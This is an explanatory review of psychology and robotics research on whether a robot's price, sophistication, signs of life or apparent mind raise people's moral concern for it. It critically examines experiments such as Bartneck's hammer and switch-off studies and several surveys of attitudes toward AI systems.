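# Does the sophistication or price of an artifact raise its perceived moral status?

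## What the question asks and how concern for a machine is measured

Perceived moral status is the degree to which people judge that a thing matters morally for its own sake, so that harming it wrongs the thing and not only its owner. Since at least the 2000s, psychologists and robotics researchers have asked whether people see any moral status in machines, and whether they see more in expensive or advanced ones. In an early experiment, reported in *To kill a mockingbird robot* (2007), Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues had students break small robots with a hammer. The researchers granted that people hesitate more over a jewelled Fabergé egg than over a chocolate Nestlé one. Smashing the Fabergé egg does it no wrong, however reluctant people are to do it. People may hesitate to break a costly robot in the same way, without believing it would be wronged, and this difficulty has persisted in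 later research.

Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, distinguishes the degree to which people perceive a robot as an object of moral concern from the philosophical questions of whether a robot can have moral status and whether anyone ought to grant it. A "perceived moral patient" is something that an observer believes can benefit or suffer at the hands of others, whether or not it actually can. Research on such beliefs started late. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, found 294 scholarly items on the wider topic, and psychologists were the lead authors of only 20. They also warn that people can give an artificial entity moral consideration without crediting it with intrinsic moral value. For example, someone may favour a law against robot abuse purely for the sake of public decency.

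### Reasons for not breaking a thing

Someone about to kick a delivery robot down a flight of stairs might stop for any of three reasons. They might think that the company that owns the robot would have to pay for the damage, that ruining a working machine would be a waste even if its owner didn't mind, or that the robot itself would be the victim. Only the last thought involves perceived moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Grounds of Moral Status*, defines moral status as mattering morally, to some degree, for one's own sake. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, gives the contrasting example of a painting, which people may well have a duty not to destroy needlessly, but only for the sake of those who care about it. Sebo therefore distinguishes moral standing from economic, aesthetic and cultural value, since a thing can have great value of these kinds without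 having any moral standing.

Kant drew the contrast most sharply in his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He wrote that whatever has a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while whatever has dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. He gave dignity only to morality and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality, so on his view a higher price brings a thing no closer to dignity. Ordinary judgement need not follow Kant, but his distinction suggests a rough check, whether an identical replacement would make up for the loss. It would for a dishwasher but not for a wedding ring. Since nobody thinks a ring has moral status, the check works better for ruling moral status out than for ruling it in.

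People give different reasons for objecting to the mistreatment of robots. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed each of 201 participants one of three videos of people mistreating a robot, then asked open questions. One participant objected to mistreating "expensive property", another to a "waste of materials", and another felt that the robot "was being seriously mistreated". Many judged the person doing the kicking. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Kant classed animals as things but made a similar argument against cruelty to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he worried that cruel habits would carry over to the treatment of humans. Someone who objects to robot abuse for this reason can be sincere and very angry and still think that the robot has not been wronged.

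Bartneck and colleagues proposed a way to rule out concern for the owner's loss. They reasoned that people who regard a robot as a machine should have no problem destroying it once its owner has given permission, while people who regard it as alive are likely to hesitate anyway. This reasoning is sound up to a point. An owner who gives permission has accepted the loss, so any remaining reluctance needs some other explanation.

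Participants who have permission to destroy a robot may still hesitate because they dislike waste. A guest invited to smash the host's Fabergé egg would surely hesitate too, but not out of concern for the egg. The guest might also dislike being someone who smashes things, or doubt that the host is serious. Such doubt is reasonable in a laboratory, where participants know that psychologists use cover stories. Experimenters could reduce the concern about waste by telling participants that the robot will be scrapped that afternoon, or that all its parts will be used in another robot. People can also see something as alive without thinking it matters morally, as when they mow a lawn without qualms. And a participant who does destroy the robot may only be obeying the experimenter, so the permission test provides little information about those who comply at once.

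### What comes bundled with a high price

Price means what an artifact costs to buy or replace, whether researchers state the figure or people guess it. Sophistication is harder to define. A machine can be advanced in its engineering (the number and quality of its motors, sensors and processors), in the tasks it performs, as a chess program is, or in its social and emotional behaviour, such as how convincingly it responds to a touch or a voice.

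These differences matter because they may suggest different kinds of mind. Attributed experience is the belief that a thing can feel, for instance, pain or fear, while attributed agency is the belief that it can think, plan and act on purpose. Gray and colleagues popularized this division in 2007 with a survey about the minds of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 people in the United States rated the agency and experience of 14 AI systems and 12 other entities on scales from 0 to 100. Agency covered how far an entity can plan, work towards goals and control itself, and experience covered how far it can feel pain and pleasure.

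Cicero, a program by Meta that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored highest of the 14 AI systems for agency, with 39 points. Jennie, a robotic puppy that responds to touch and sound with realistic movements and noises, scored lowest, with 22. But Jennie scored highest for experience, with 17 points, while the Roomba vacuum cleaner scored 5. Jennie also received the most moral concern, at 36, while Cicero and the chess and Go program AlphaZero were in the lower group with the Roomba, which had 18. So a claim that people care more about advanced robots is hard to interpret unless it specifies how the robots are advanced. The participants saw only a picture and two sentences about each system, and several of the systems were unfamiliar to them, so the figures describe first impressions. Jennie also looks like a puppy, so its ratings could reflect its shape, its behaviour or both.

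Real robots seldom differ in only one respect. A machine that walks, turns its head and follows a face needs motors, sensors and computing power, all of which raise its price. The same parts produce signs of life, features that make a thing look alive, such as moving by itself, pursuing a goal or reacting to its surroundings. Human likeness tends to raise the price further, since a face that can smile needs many small actuators beneath its skin. Bartneck and colleagues used the Crawling Microbug, a very cheap robot that finds its way to a flashlight with two light sensors, and contrasted it with the Geminoid HI-1, a humanlike android that cost about €200,000. If participants destroyed the Microbug but refused to touch the Geminoid, nobody could tell whether the reason was price, engineering, human likeness or how alive each robot looked. Each of these differences is a confound for the others,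 meaning that it could explain the result as well as the difference under study.

Leaving the price unstated does not separate it from sophistication, because people guess it. Bartneck and colleagues expected people to assume that a more lifelike robot was more expensive. People can presumably also infer sophistication from price, and may suppose that a robot that costs as much as a house can do remarkable things. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change only the stated price or only the machine's behaviour. It is also worth asking participants afterwards what they believed about the factor that was meant to stay constant.

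Differences in how robots are treated can also confound the comparison. In one of the three videos that Yang and colleagues used, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the other two, people laughed at, kicked and pushed a two-legged robot and a humanoid. Viewers of the kicking videos were about 1.1 points angrier than viewers of the spider video, and the average across all viewers was 3.8. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to human likeness. But mockery and kicking look like bullying whatever the robot's shape, while one viewer thought the removal of the spider's legs was "probably a test". Human likeness and the type of treatment may both have contributed to the anger.

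### Measures of moral concern

Moral concern means the attitudes and behaviour that researchers use to measure perceived moral status. The simplest measure is a rating of wrongness. Ladak and colleagues asked how morally wrong it would be to harm each entity and how much the entity deserves moral concern, then averaged the two answers. They accept that these questions cannot fully separate concern for a machine from concern about damaging someone's property, since smashing a neighbour's car is also morally wrong. A supplementary analysis led them to think property was an unlikely explanation of their findings. Still, a river in the same study scored very low on experience but higher on moral concern than any of the AI systems. Some participants may believe that rivers matter for their own sake, while others may have been thinking of the people who drink from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia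 of Philosophy cautions against inferring moral status from the degree of wrongness, because it may be worse for a parent to kill their own child than a stranger's even though the two children have the same status.

Better questions can partly separate concern for a robot from concern for property. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) has a scale on which participants judge harming a robot, letting it die, forcing it into decisions against its will and exploiting it for personal gain. An owner who exploits their own robot damages nobody else's property, so disapproval of that must have another basis. But the wording assumes, for example, that robots have a will, and a respondent who thinks they don't can only disagree or answer as if they did. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, asked whether the treatment in a video was morally acceptable and then had participants consider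 the same acts toward an animal. This comparison helps because pets and livestock also have owners and prices. If people condemn kicking a dog far more than kicking a robot of equal value, property cannot explain the difference.

Ratings of moral consideration can be higher for a machine that is worth less. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, cite studies by Küster and colleagues and by Ward and colleagues in which people gave visibly damaged robots more moral consideration than undamaged ones. A damaged robot normally sells for less, so people who cared only about property would be expected to give it less consideration, unless the damage made them think of the repair cost.

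In a sacrifice dilemma, participants decide whether to give up one individual to save others. Ladak and colleagues report earlier work in which people were less willing to sacrifice robots that had a capacity for experience. How well such a dilemma separates moral concern from concern for property depends on who or what would be saved instead. Someone who would let a human come to harm rather than lose a robot is probably not thinking of the purchase price, but few people are likely to choose that way. If nearly everyone sacrifices the robot, the dilemma cannot detect small differences in concern. If the choice is between two robots, participants may save the more expensive one solely because of its price.

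A hesitation measure records how long a person waits, or how often they protest, before carrying out an instruction to harm or switch off a robot. If the owner has given permission, the owner's loss can't explain the hesitation, but reluctance to waste the robot or confusion about the instruction still can. Bartneck and colleagues had meant to time the pause before the first blow and count the experimenter's promptings, but they lost both measurements because their camera recorded no sound. For a follow-up, they replaced the hammer with an off switch. This is an improvement because switching a robot off breaks nothing, so neither the owner's loss nor waste gives much reason to hesitate, unless the robot loses valuable stored data when it is switched off.

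Destructive behaviour is the hardest measure to interpret. Bartneck and colleagues counted hammer blows and broken pieces, and sorted the damaged robots into five levels of damage. Across 25 participants, the number of blows did not correlate significantly with the number of pieces. A single heavy blow may reflect indifference or a wish to spare the robot suffering. A series of light taps may reflect pity, a wish to save the parts, or trouble with the hammer. The method also uses up one robot per participant, which in practice limits it to cheap robots and makes it poorly suited to testing whether a high price matters.

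Donations have the advantage that participants give up something of their own, but what a donation shows about their concern for a robot depends on where the money goes. Paying for a robot's repair restores the owner's property and prevents waste, so the donor's motive could be any reason for not breaking a thing. Giving to a campaign against cruelty to robots is closer to moral concern, though a donor might also do so out of worry about bullies.

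Researchers can repeat any measure on an ordinary object that costs as much as the robot, such as a coffee machine or a vase. If people wait as long before smashing the vase as before smashing the robot, the pause is not evidence that they credit the robot with moral status.

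## The view that signs of life matter and price does not

In a series of papers from 2007 onwards, the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck and colleagues argued that people hesitate to destroy a robot because it seems alive. On this view, people may guess that a lifelike robot was expensive, but price plays at most a secondary part in their hesitation. There is good evidence that simple behaviour can make a machine seem alive, but much less that seeming alive makes people hesitate to destroy it.

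### Seeing life in movement

People can see life in things that have no price. Bartneck and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologists Tremoulet and Feldman in which a single object on a computer screen seemed alive to people purely because of how it moved. Shapes on a screen are especially likely to seem alive if they swerve, steer around obstacles or head for a goal.

This sensitivity to movement starts early. Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, recount the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget's finding that children at first consider everything that moves to be alive, then only things that move without an outside push or pull, and eventually only things that breathe and grow. *Preschoolers’ anthropomorphizing of robots* describes one of the first studies to show infants a self-propelled robot, in which babies as young as nine months became upset and paid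 closer attention. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) report in *The minds of machines* that 18-month-olds are more likely to follow a robot's gaze if it has responded to other people. Bartneck and Hu speculate that adults, who know that robots neither breathe nor grow, may still see a robot as "sort of alive".

The research on moving shapes is weaker evidence for perceived life than it first appears. In *Does The Design Of A Robot Influence Its Animacy and Perceived Intelligence?*, Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009) found that only two of the 79 references in a review of the field dealt directly with animacy, the technical term for seeming alive. Most were about causality and intention. Tremoulet and Feldman had asked people to rate "particles" under a microscope from definitely not alive to definitely alive, and Bartneck and colleagues doubted that the question made much sense.

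Bartneck and colleagues note that people care little about the rights of bacteria and treat dogs and cats better than ants. Their explanation is that people tend to grant more rights to more intelligent beings. They therefore expected people to hesitate more before destroying a robot that behaved intelligently, because it would seem more alive. But ants are as alive as dogs, so if intelligence explains why people treat dogs better, it could also affect how people treat a robot, whether or not the robot seems alive.

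### The hammer experiment

Bartneck and colleagues tested their idea with the Crawling Microbug, the cheap light-following toy, because they needed two versions of one robot that differed only in how intelligent they seemed. The toy's two light sensors can be adjusted separately, so it can follow a flashlight well or badly without any change to its parts.

The researchers' first attempt to make one version of the robot seem smarter than the other failed. In a pretest, 16 students guided the robot with a flashlight in a dark room and completed four set tasks. The "smart" version had both sensors at full sensitivity. The "stupid" version had one sensor at medium, so it pulled to one side. On a seven-point scale of intelligence, the students rated the smart version 4.00 and the stupid version 4.38, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers could not make the smart version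 any smarter, so they turned one of the stupid version's sensors down to its minimum, which made it drive around at random. They also dropped the set tasks, because participants would have taken success or failure at them as the measure of intelligence.

Twenty-five industrial design students at Eindhoven University of Technology took part in the main experiment and were paid €5 each. Eleven got the stupid robot and 14 got the smart one. The experimenter told them that the study was testing genetic algorithms, programs that improve over generations by a kind of artificial selection, and that cameras and a laptop would assess the robot's behaviour. Each student played with the robot for three minutes, until the laptop sounded an alarm. The verdict was always that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter then gave the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot immediately,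 so that it could not pass its genes to the next generation.

The robot counted as dead once it stopped moving and its lights were off. The researchers had glued the batteries to the case so the first blow would not knock them loose. If a student hesitated or asked questions, the experimenter repeated that killing the robot was absolutely necessary for the study. The experimenter would have stopped only after three refusals in a row.

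| | Stupid robot (11 students) | Smart robot (14 students) | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rated intelligence, out of 7 | 2.50 | 3.63 | p = .006 |
| Mean number of hammer blows | 9.64 | 3.36 | p = .045 |
| Mean number of pieces | 6.91 | 4.86 | Not significant |
| Robots in the two worst of five damage levels | 8 of 11 | 9 of 14 | p = .625 across all levels |

Students hit the stupid robot almost three times as often as the smart one. If the sensor setting had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in 22 (p = .045), just under the usual limit of one in 20. The researchers compared three measures of destruction, which raises the odds that at least one would show a difference by chance, and a common correction for this would require a p-value below about .017. The two groups also left their robots in much the same condition. Bartneck and colleagues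 describe the results as more an indication than solid proof.

The number of blows could also depend on how the robot moved. Students had to keep hitting until the robot was dead, and a robot that drives around at random may be harder to hit squarely than one that follows a light, so some of the extra blows may have been misses. Students who had watched a robot wander aimlessly also had good reason to accept the cover story that it was a failed design. Students whose robot had followed the flashlight might have held back because they thought it wasteful to destroy something that worked, even if they didn't think it was alive.

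Bartneck and colleagues also checked how well they could tell which robot a student had been given from the destruction alone. A statistical rule based on the numbers of blows and pieces classified 19 of the 25 cases correctly (76%). Because the groups were unequal, always guessing "smart" would have been right in 14 cases (56%), a higher baseline than the 50% chance level the researchers use. The rule therefore got only five more cases right than this simple guess. The researchers also appear to have tested the rule on the same 25 students whose data they used to build it, which usually makes a rule look more accurate than it would be with new people.

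During the sessions, the researchers noticed that women and men were destroying the robots differently, so they added gender to the analysis. Women rated the robot as more intelligent than men did (3.63 against 2.80) and broke it into fewer pieces (4.1 against 6.9). They also hit it more often (8.1 blows against 4.8), although that difference was not significant. This fits poorly with the hypothesis, which predicts that people who see more intelligence in the robot will hit it less. Bartneck and colleagues thought from the videos that the women had more trouble with the hammer, and Bartneck and Hu later suggested that the women had had less practice. Splitting the students by gender left five to nine in each group. Men with the stupid robot broke it into 9.3 pieces on average, while the other three groups averaged between 4.0 and 5.2.

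Even a clear difference in damage would have been hard to interpret. The videos showed some students striking one hard blow, which could have been a mercy killing, and others starting gently and then hitting harder, perhaps to do no more damage than necessary. The researchers also had no hesitation times because of the camera fault, though Bartneck and Hu later wrote that the sound was missing for only two thirds of the participants.

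The students' remarks fit the view that they saw the robot as more than a gadget. One "didn't like to kill the poor boy", another called the robot "innocent", and a third exclaimed, "This is inhumane!" Almost all of them giggled or laughed towards the end. Bartneck and colleagues compare this with the nervous laughter in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Bartneck and Hu also restaged with a robot receiving the electric shocks. But the experimenter had talked of killing and genes, which may have made the students think of a living thing. This wording could explain why students with either robot felt bad, but not why they hit one robot more often, since both groups heard the same words.

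### The reply to the cost explanation

Bartneck and colleagues raise the objection that the smart robot may simply have looked more expensive, and they offer three replies. The first is that the objection presupposes that the students considered the robot to be dead. They argue that someone about to kill a horse would think about taking a life before thinking about the financial loss. This is probably true of horses, but the experiment was meant to find out whether the students regarded the robot as at all like a horse.

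Their second reply is that people would naturally assume that a more lifelike robot costs more, but would not automatically see a robot as more alive because it is expensive. A machine full of sensors and motors may cost a great deal, but even simple shapes on a screen seem alive. This sounds right, since nobody thinks a gold watch is more alive than a plastic one. But it doesn't answer the objection, which was about why people spare the robot. Price could make them hold back without making the robot seem any more alive, just as it would with the Fabergé egg.

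In their third reply, Bartneck and colleagues propose that future studies measure how alive the robot seems to each participant and compare this with the participant's behavior. If the two are unrelated, researchers may turn to "secondary factors" such as cost. If they are related, Bartneck and colleagues think that how alive the robots seem would probably also explain any difference in how expensive they appear.

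The check could easily give the wrong answer, because apparent intelligence can make a robot seem both alive and expensive. Suppose participants care only about price. Those who find the robot clever will tend to rate it as more alive and to assume it contains costly electronics, and they will hit it less because of the assumed cost. The researchers would find that the people who saw the most life did the least damage, even though seeing life had not affected anyone's behaviour.

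Researchers could also ask participants to guess the robot's price, then check whether those who see more life in the robot still hesitate more than others who guess the same price. Even then, people might be responding directly to the robot's intelligence.

Bartneck and colleagues predicted that the effects they had found with a simple toy would be even stronger with more sophisticated and humanlike robots, just as people have some concerns about killing a mouse and more about killing a horse. They could not afford to test this. Even if the prediction came true, it would not show that signs of life matter more than price. An android costs more than a toy, and a horse costs more than a mouse, so people who care about cost should also be more careful with the android and the horse.

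### The same robot with better advice and better manners

A sounder approach is to change only how the robot behaves, so that its parts, and therefore its real price, stay constant. The hammer experiment did this by varying the sensor settings, and the follow-up with an off switch did it by varying the robot's conversation. That follow-up, *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, also 2007), used the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a cat-like face that 13 small motors can move into expressions of happiness, surprise, anger or sadness.

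Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden sequence of colours, with the iCat as a partner. The robot gave some participants intelligent suggestions and others poor ones. It was also either agreeable, asking kindly if it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn. An experimenter in another room controlled it according to a script.

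The instructions had warned participants that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the order came over a walkie-talkie, the iCat begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as participants turned the dial that switched it off. Nobody urged them on, and they were free to leave it running, but all of them switched it off.

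The researchers timed the delay from the order until the dial reached "off". The average times in seconds were:

| | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 | 17.7 |
| Intelligent suggestions | 15.3 | 34.5 |

Both intelligence (p = .048) and agreeableness (p = .015) made a significant difference. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, so nearly all of the delay came before people touched it or while they were making up their minds. The researchers excluded seven of the 49 participants because a software error had given them the same game repeatedly, and four because of irregularities in the procedure. The samples were again small, with eight people in each of the two groups with an intelligent robot and 11 in each of the others. Times in the group with the longest delay had a standard deviation of 23 seconds, so a few very slow people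 could have raised its average considerably.

The effect of good manners is the hardest to explain by price. An iCat that gives clever advice might contain more expensive software, but few people would think a polite robot costs more than a rude one. Enjoyment doesn't explain the effect of intelligence, since participants said they liked playing with the unintelligent robot more (about 5.3 out of 7, against 4.4).

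Bartneck and colleagues conclude that intelligent robots seem more alive. They reason that participants were returning a favour to a robot that had helped them, and that sparing it would count as a favour only if switching it off were bad for the robot, which requires it to be alive to some degree. But they inferred how alive the iCat seemed from the hesitation itself, without measuring it separately. People may also take longer to interrupt a polite speaker, even a machine, and the warning about erased memory gave them something to regret losing. Bartneck made a similar point in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*, saying that people hesitate "in particular" if the robot would lose its memory or personality. A good Mastermind partner is a greater loss than a bad one, so a dislike of waste could still have contributed.

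A 2009 paper by Bartneck and colleagues added the missing measure of how alive the robot seemed, the kind of check the hammer paper had called for. They repeated the game and the dial with 62 students in Kyoto, 27 of whom played with the iCat and 35 with Robovie II, a 114-centimetre robot with movable arms. Both robots gave equally good advice. Afterwards the students rated their robot on six scales, such as dead to alive and mechanical to organic.

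Students who thought the robot more intelligent also tended to think it more alive. The correlation was .56, so one rating accounted for about 31% of the variance in the other. But neither rating was significantly correlated with how long students hesitated. By the rule in the hammer paper, researchers should therefore now consider cost. However, a sample of 62 can easily miss a weak correlation, and because every student got good advice, perceived intelligence may not have varied enough to affect hesitation. Students also hesitated about equally long over the two robots, although they rated Robovie as more intelligent. Bartneck and colleagues took all this as a sign that a robot's behaviour may matter more than its body. Their results support the idea that intelligence makes a robot seem alive, but not that seeming alive makes people hesitate.

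### A robot dog that moves by itself

In a study of 5- and 7-year-olds, Chernyak and Gary varied only whether a robot dog seemed to move on its own or to follow a remote control. They presented the work at a 2014 conference as *Autonomous Movement Predicts Children's Moral Regard and Prosocial Behavior* and published a journal article in 2016. Flanagan and colleagues report that, in the 2016 article, children attributed more emotions and physical experiences to the dog that seemed autonomous and showed more moral concern for it.

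This comparison isolates the belief that a thing moves by itself, one of the basic signs of life. The dog's body stays the same, so its size, animal shape and material quality cannot explain the difference. Five-year-olds also probably know little about what robots cost. The two versions still differ in apparent sophistication, since a dog that finds its own way is a more advanced machine than one that needs a driver.

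Flanagan and colleagues later borrowed questions from this work, asking children whether it was okay to hit the machine and whether it was okay to yell at it. The question about yelling helps separate moral concern from concern for property, because yelling doesn't damage the machine or cost its owner anything. A child who objects to yelling at a robot dog may be thinking of good manners or of the dog's feelings, but is unlikely to be thinking of its price.

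Other work with children suggests that signs of life do not always lead to better treatment. *Influence of Animallike Affective Non-verbal Behavior on Children's Perceptions* compared versions of an animal-shaped robot and found that children credited it with more mental abilities when it expressed emotion as an animal would. Children who rated its social attributes more highly were less accepting of cruelty towards it, but those who credited it with more mental abilities generally were not. Children may therefore be more protective of a robot that seems friendly than of one that merely seems to have a mind, which would fit the effect of good manners on the adults who played with the iCat.

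*Young Children's Indiscriminate Helping Behavior Toward a Humanoid Robot* varied how autonomous and how friendly a humanoid seemed. Children helped it about as much regardless of these differences. The experiment did not include a condition where the robot needed no help, so some children may have joined in simply because they liked interacting with it.

### A toy bug with a life story

Darling and colleagues (2015) asked people to strike a cheap robotic bug with a mallet and measured how long they hesitated. They kept the robot and its behaviour the same, but introduced it to some people with a personal story. According to Schömbs, Klein and Roesler (2023), in *Feeling with a robot*, the results suggest that describing a robot in human terms can increase people's emotional responses to it.

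The experiment isolates anthropomorphism that comes from words alone, because a story adds no sensors or motors and does not change how the toy moves. Any extra hesitation therefore counts against the idea that people respond only to a robot's price or engineering, and against the idea that they respond only to visible signs of life. However, people may also hesitate out of concern for the owner. A toy with a name and a history sounds like one that somebody is fond of, and people may not want to smash another person's favourite toy even if it cost very little.

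Later studies of such descriptions have had mixed results. Schömbs and colleagues describe one in which people were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save a group of humans if they had read a humanlike description of it, whatever it looked like. In another, people gave more money to repair a robot after reading a technical description than after a humanlike one. The researchers suspected that the humanlike description had hidden the practical need for the money. When they made the value of the repair explicit, people gave slightly more after the humanlike description.

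Schömbs and colleagues then ran their own online experiment with 180 people. Some read about a robot named Charlie, who had lived in the laboratory for years and had just enjoyed playing board games with his robot friends. Others read about a robot with 20 degrees of freedom, infrared scanning and two kinds of camera. After completing a task under the robot's instructions, participants could sign a petition or a guestbook for it, or leave. The personal story did not significantly increase their empathy or willingness to sign.

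## The view that advanced abilities raise concern by suggesting a mind

According to a theory that the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner helped to develop, people care about harming a thing to the extent that they believe it has a mind. Ladak and colleagues summarize the theory as saying that attributing agency to a thing leads people to hold it responsible for what it does, and attributing experience to it leads them to think that others can wrong it. On this view, a faster processor or a more complicated program should add little to a machine's perceived moral status, whatever it cost, unless it makes people think that the machine can feel.

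Computing power alone does not seem to suggest feelings. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) gave 45 people one of three descriptions of an imaginary supercomputer: like a normal computer but much more powerful, able to plan and control itself, or able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions. Participants then rated its capacity for pain and fear from 1 to 5. The powerful computer and the one that could plan both scored 1.03, while the one with emotions scored 4.53. Gray and Wegner collected these ratings only to check that people had taken in the descriptions, and each group had only about 15 members. Participants presumably assumed that a supercomputer is very expensive, but almost none of them took that as a reason to credit it with feelings.

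People may nevertheless expect feelings to come with technical progress. In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) surveyed 300 people in the United States and found that they credited future AIs with more emotional capacity than current ones and valued them more as feeling entities. But the word "future" may have made participants think of films about robots with feelings as much as of better engineering.

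### Varying eleven features at once

A robot that expresses emotions usually also has a face, a voice and complex software. A conjoint experiment separates the effects of such features by asking people to choose between imaginary options that combine them differently. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis showed 1,163 people in the United States descriptions of two AIs side by side and asked which would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant made 13 choices. The descriptions listed seven features from a pool of 11, and for most features a computer chose at random from "not at all", "somewhat" and "to a great extent".

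Because each feature is assigned independently at random, the AIs that express a lot of emotion are, on average, just as intelligent, autonomous and humanlike as those that express none. If participants choose the emotional ones more often, differences in the other listed features can't explain it. A feature's effect is how much more or less often people choose an AI that has it. For example, participants were 6.2 percentage points more likely to choose a somewhat autonomous AI than one with no autonomy.

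The table gives the effects in percentage points. The first two columns of figures compare each level with "not at all", and the last gives the change from "somewhat" to "to a great extent".

| Feature | Somewhat | To a great extent | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 11.3 | 23.7 | 12.4 |
| Expresses emotions | 10.1 | 22.1 | 12.0 |
| Recognizes emotions | 10.9 | 18.4 | 7.5 |
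| Cooperates with humans | 9.9 | 17.6 | 7.7 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 6.7 | 12.2 | 5.5 |
| Uses human language | 7.0 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Is autonomous | 6.2 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Has a complex program | 5.5 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| Is intelligent | – | – | 8.4 |

A human-like body added 15.9 points compared with having no body, while a robot-like body added 6.6. Companion AIs scored 8 to 12 points higher than AIs with other purposes, such as working for a business.

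Every feature made a significant difference, but expressing emotions had more than twice the effect of being autonomous or having a complex program. Program complexity, the feature closest to sophistication in the engineering sense, had the smallest effect. Even that effect may have depended on people attributing a mind to the AI. The researchers cite a study by Shank and DeSanti in which people who learned about an AI's program were slightly more inclined to see a mind in it.

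Intelligence doesn't fit a simple contrast between technical and social abilities. The researchers left it out of their ranking because they gave it only two levels, reasoning that an AI without any intelligence could hardly recognize emotions or make moral judgments. It can still be compared fairly with the other features on the step from "somewhat" to "very." For intelligence, that step added 8.4 points, about twice as much as for autonomy or complexity and slightly more than for cooperation. The step added more only for moral judgment and emotion expression.

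The results also only partly support the idea that people base moral consideration on the capacity to feel. The largest effect came from acting on moral judgments, which is not a feeling. Trying to avoid damage, which in an animal would suggest pain or fear, had a fairly weak effect, though people may have pictured a robot vacuum cleaner stopping at the top of the stairs. Ladak, Harris and Anthis propose that people see AIs as a threat and give the most moral consideration to those that show good intentions. This explains the effect of cooperation better than attributed experience does. An AI that shows emotions might receive more moral consideration either because it seems to feel or because it seems friendly. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers described what the AIs did rather than what they felt. They chose this approach because some people believe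 no machine can have feelings.

The study can separate the effects of features that participants read about, but not of features they imagined. The researchers doubt that the humanlike body mattered because it suggested a mind, since the descriptions covered other signs of mind, such as emotion expression. But each participant saw only seven features, so about 40% of those who read about the AIs' bodies read nothing about whether the AIs expressed emotions. These participants could have guessed that an AI with a humanlike body had feelings, or that it was expensive, since none of the descriptions gave a price. Price is a less likely explanation for the results as a whole, because a highly complex program also sounds expensive, yet complexity added the least to perceived moral status.

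Participants had to choose one AI even if they thought it wouldn't be wrong to harm either, so the percentages show which AIs people care about more but not how much they care about any of them. The researchers asked 20 other people to explain their choices, and almost half said they had picked AIs with features that made them seem more human.

### Chatbots, game players and self-driving cars

Among real AI systems, greater ability does not consistently bring more moral concern. In a survey by Ladak and colleagues, all 14 systems received less moral concern than an ant. The game players Cicero and AlphaZero, despite the agency participants attributed to them, received less than three chatbots: ChatGPT, the companion Replika and the mental health assistant Wysa. The chatbots received less than the robot puppy Jennie, the humanoid Sophia, the four-legged industrial robot Spot and Tesla's Full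 Self-Driving car.

Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for pain and pleasure about the same as a rock's, despite its command of language. The self-driving car's abilities mostly affected how people judged it as a possible wrongdoer. The car scored 55 out of 100 on questions about how wrong it would be for it to harm someone and how much blame it would deserve for a bad outcome. This was the highest score of any AI and close to a chimpanzee's.

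Attributed experience predicted moral concern for AIs about twice as strongly as attributed agency did. Each extra point of experience on the 100-point scale was associated with 0.43 points more moral concern, and each extra point of agency with 0.20 more. Agency predicted concern more strongly for AIs than for the people, animals and other things in the survey, possibly because participants saw so little feeling in any of the AIs that they relied on other signs of a mind.

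Attributed mind leaves much of the difference in moral concern between systems unexplained. Jennie scored 12 points higher than the Roomba vacuum cleaner for experience. At 0.43 points of moral concern per point of experience, that would give Jennie about five points more concern, but the actual gap was 17.5 points. Agency cannot explain the rest, because Jennie had the lowest agency score. Ladak and colleagues suggest that a physical body may matter, since the four systems that received the most concern all have one, but the Roomba also has one and received the least. Spot and the Tesla cost far more than a Roomba, which could have raised their scores. Price is unlikely to explain why Jennie outranked the Tesla, however, because people probably assumed that a car costs more than a robotic puppy.

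### Sacrificing a robot to save injured people

A survey of this kind cannot show that attributing feelings to a robot causes moral concern, because people who already care about a robot may be more willing to believe that it feels. In *Saving the robot or the human?*, Nijssen, Müller and colleagues (2019) asked participants whether they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a robot with human features or a robot that was clearly a machine. To vary the feelings attributed to it, the researchers had some participants first read a neutral story about the individual and others read one that gave it human qualities such as thoughts and feelings.

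Participants were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans, but they were more reluctant to sacrifice a robot if it looked human or was described in a humanizing story. LMU Munich, where one of the researchers worked, reported in *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019) that many participants who had read about the robot's emotions said they would sacrifice the injured people to spare it.

*Caring About Robots* (2019) reports a second experiment, designed to find out which part of the story made the difference. It compared stories in which the robot had feelings with stories in which it acted on its own initiative. The stories about feelings had the larger effect.

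This comparison also helps to rule out price. Readers were less reluctant to sacrifice a robot that acts on its own initiative than one that can feel, though both sound advanced and expensive. The effect of appearance is more open to doubt, since a robot with a human face may look more expensive than one without. IO+'s *A ‘sweet’ robot?* describes Nijssen's later doctoral research, which also suggested that a robot's behaviour and displayed emotions influence people more than whether it looks human.

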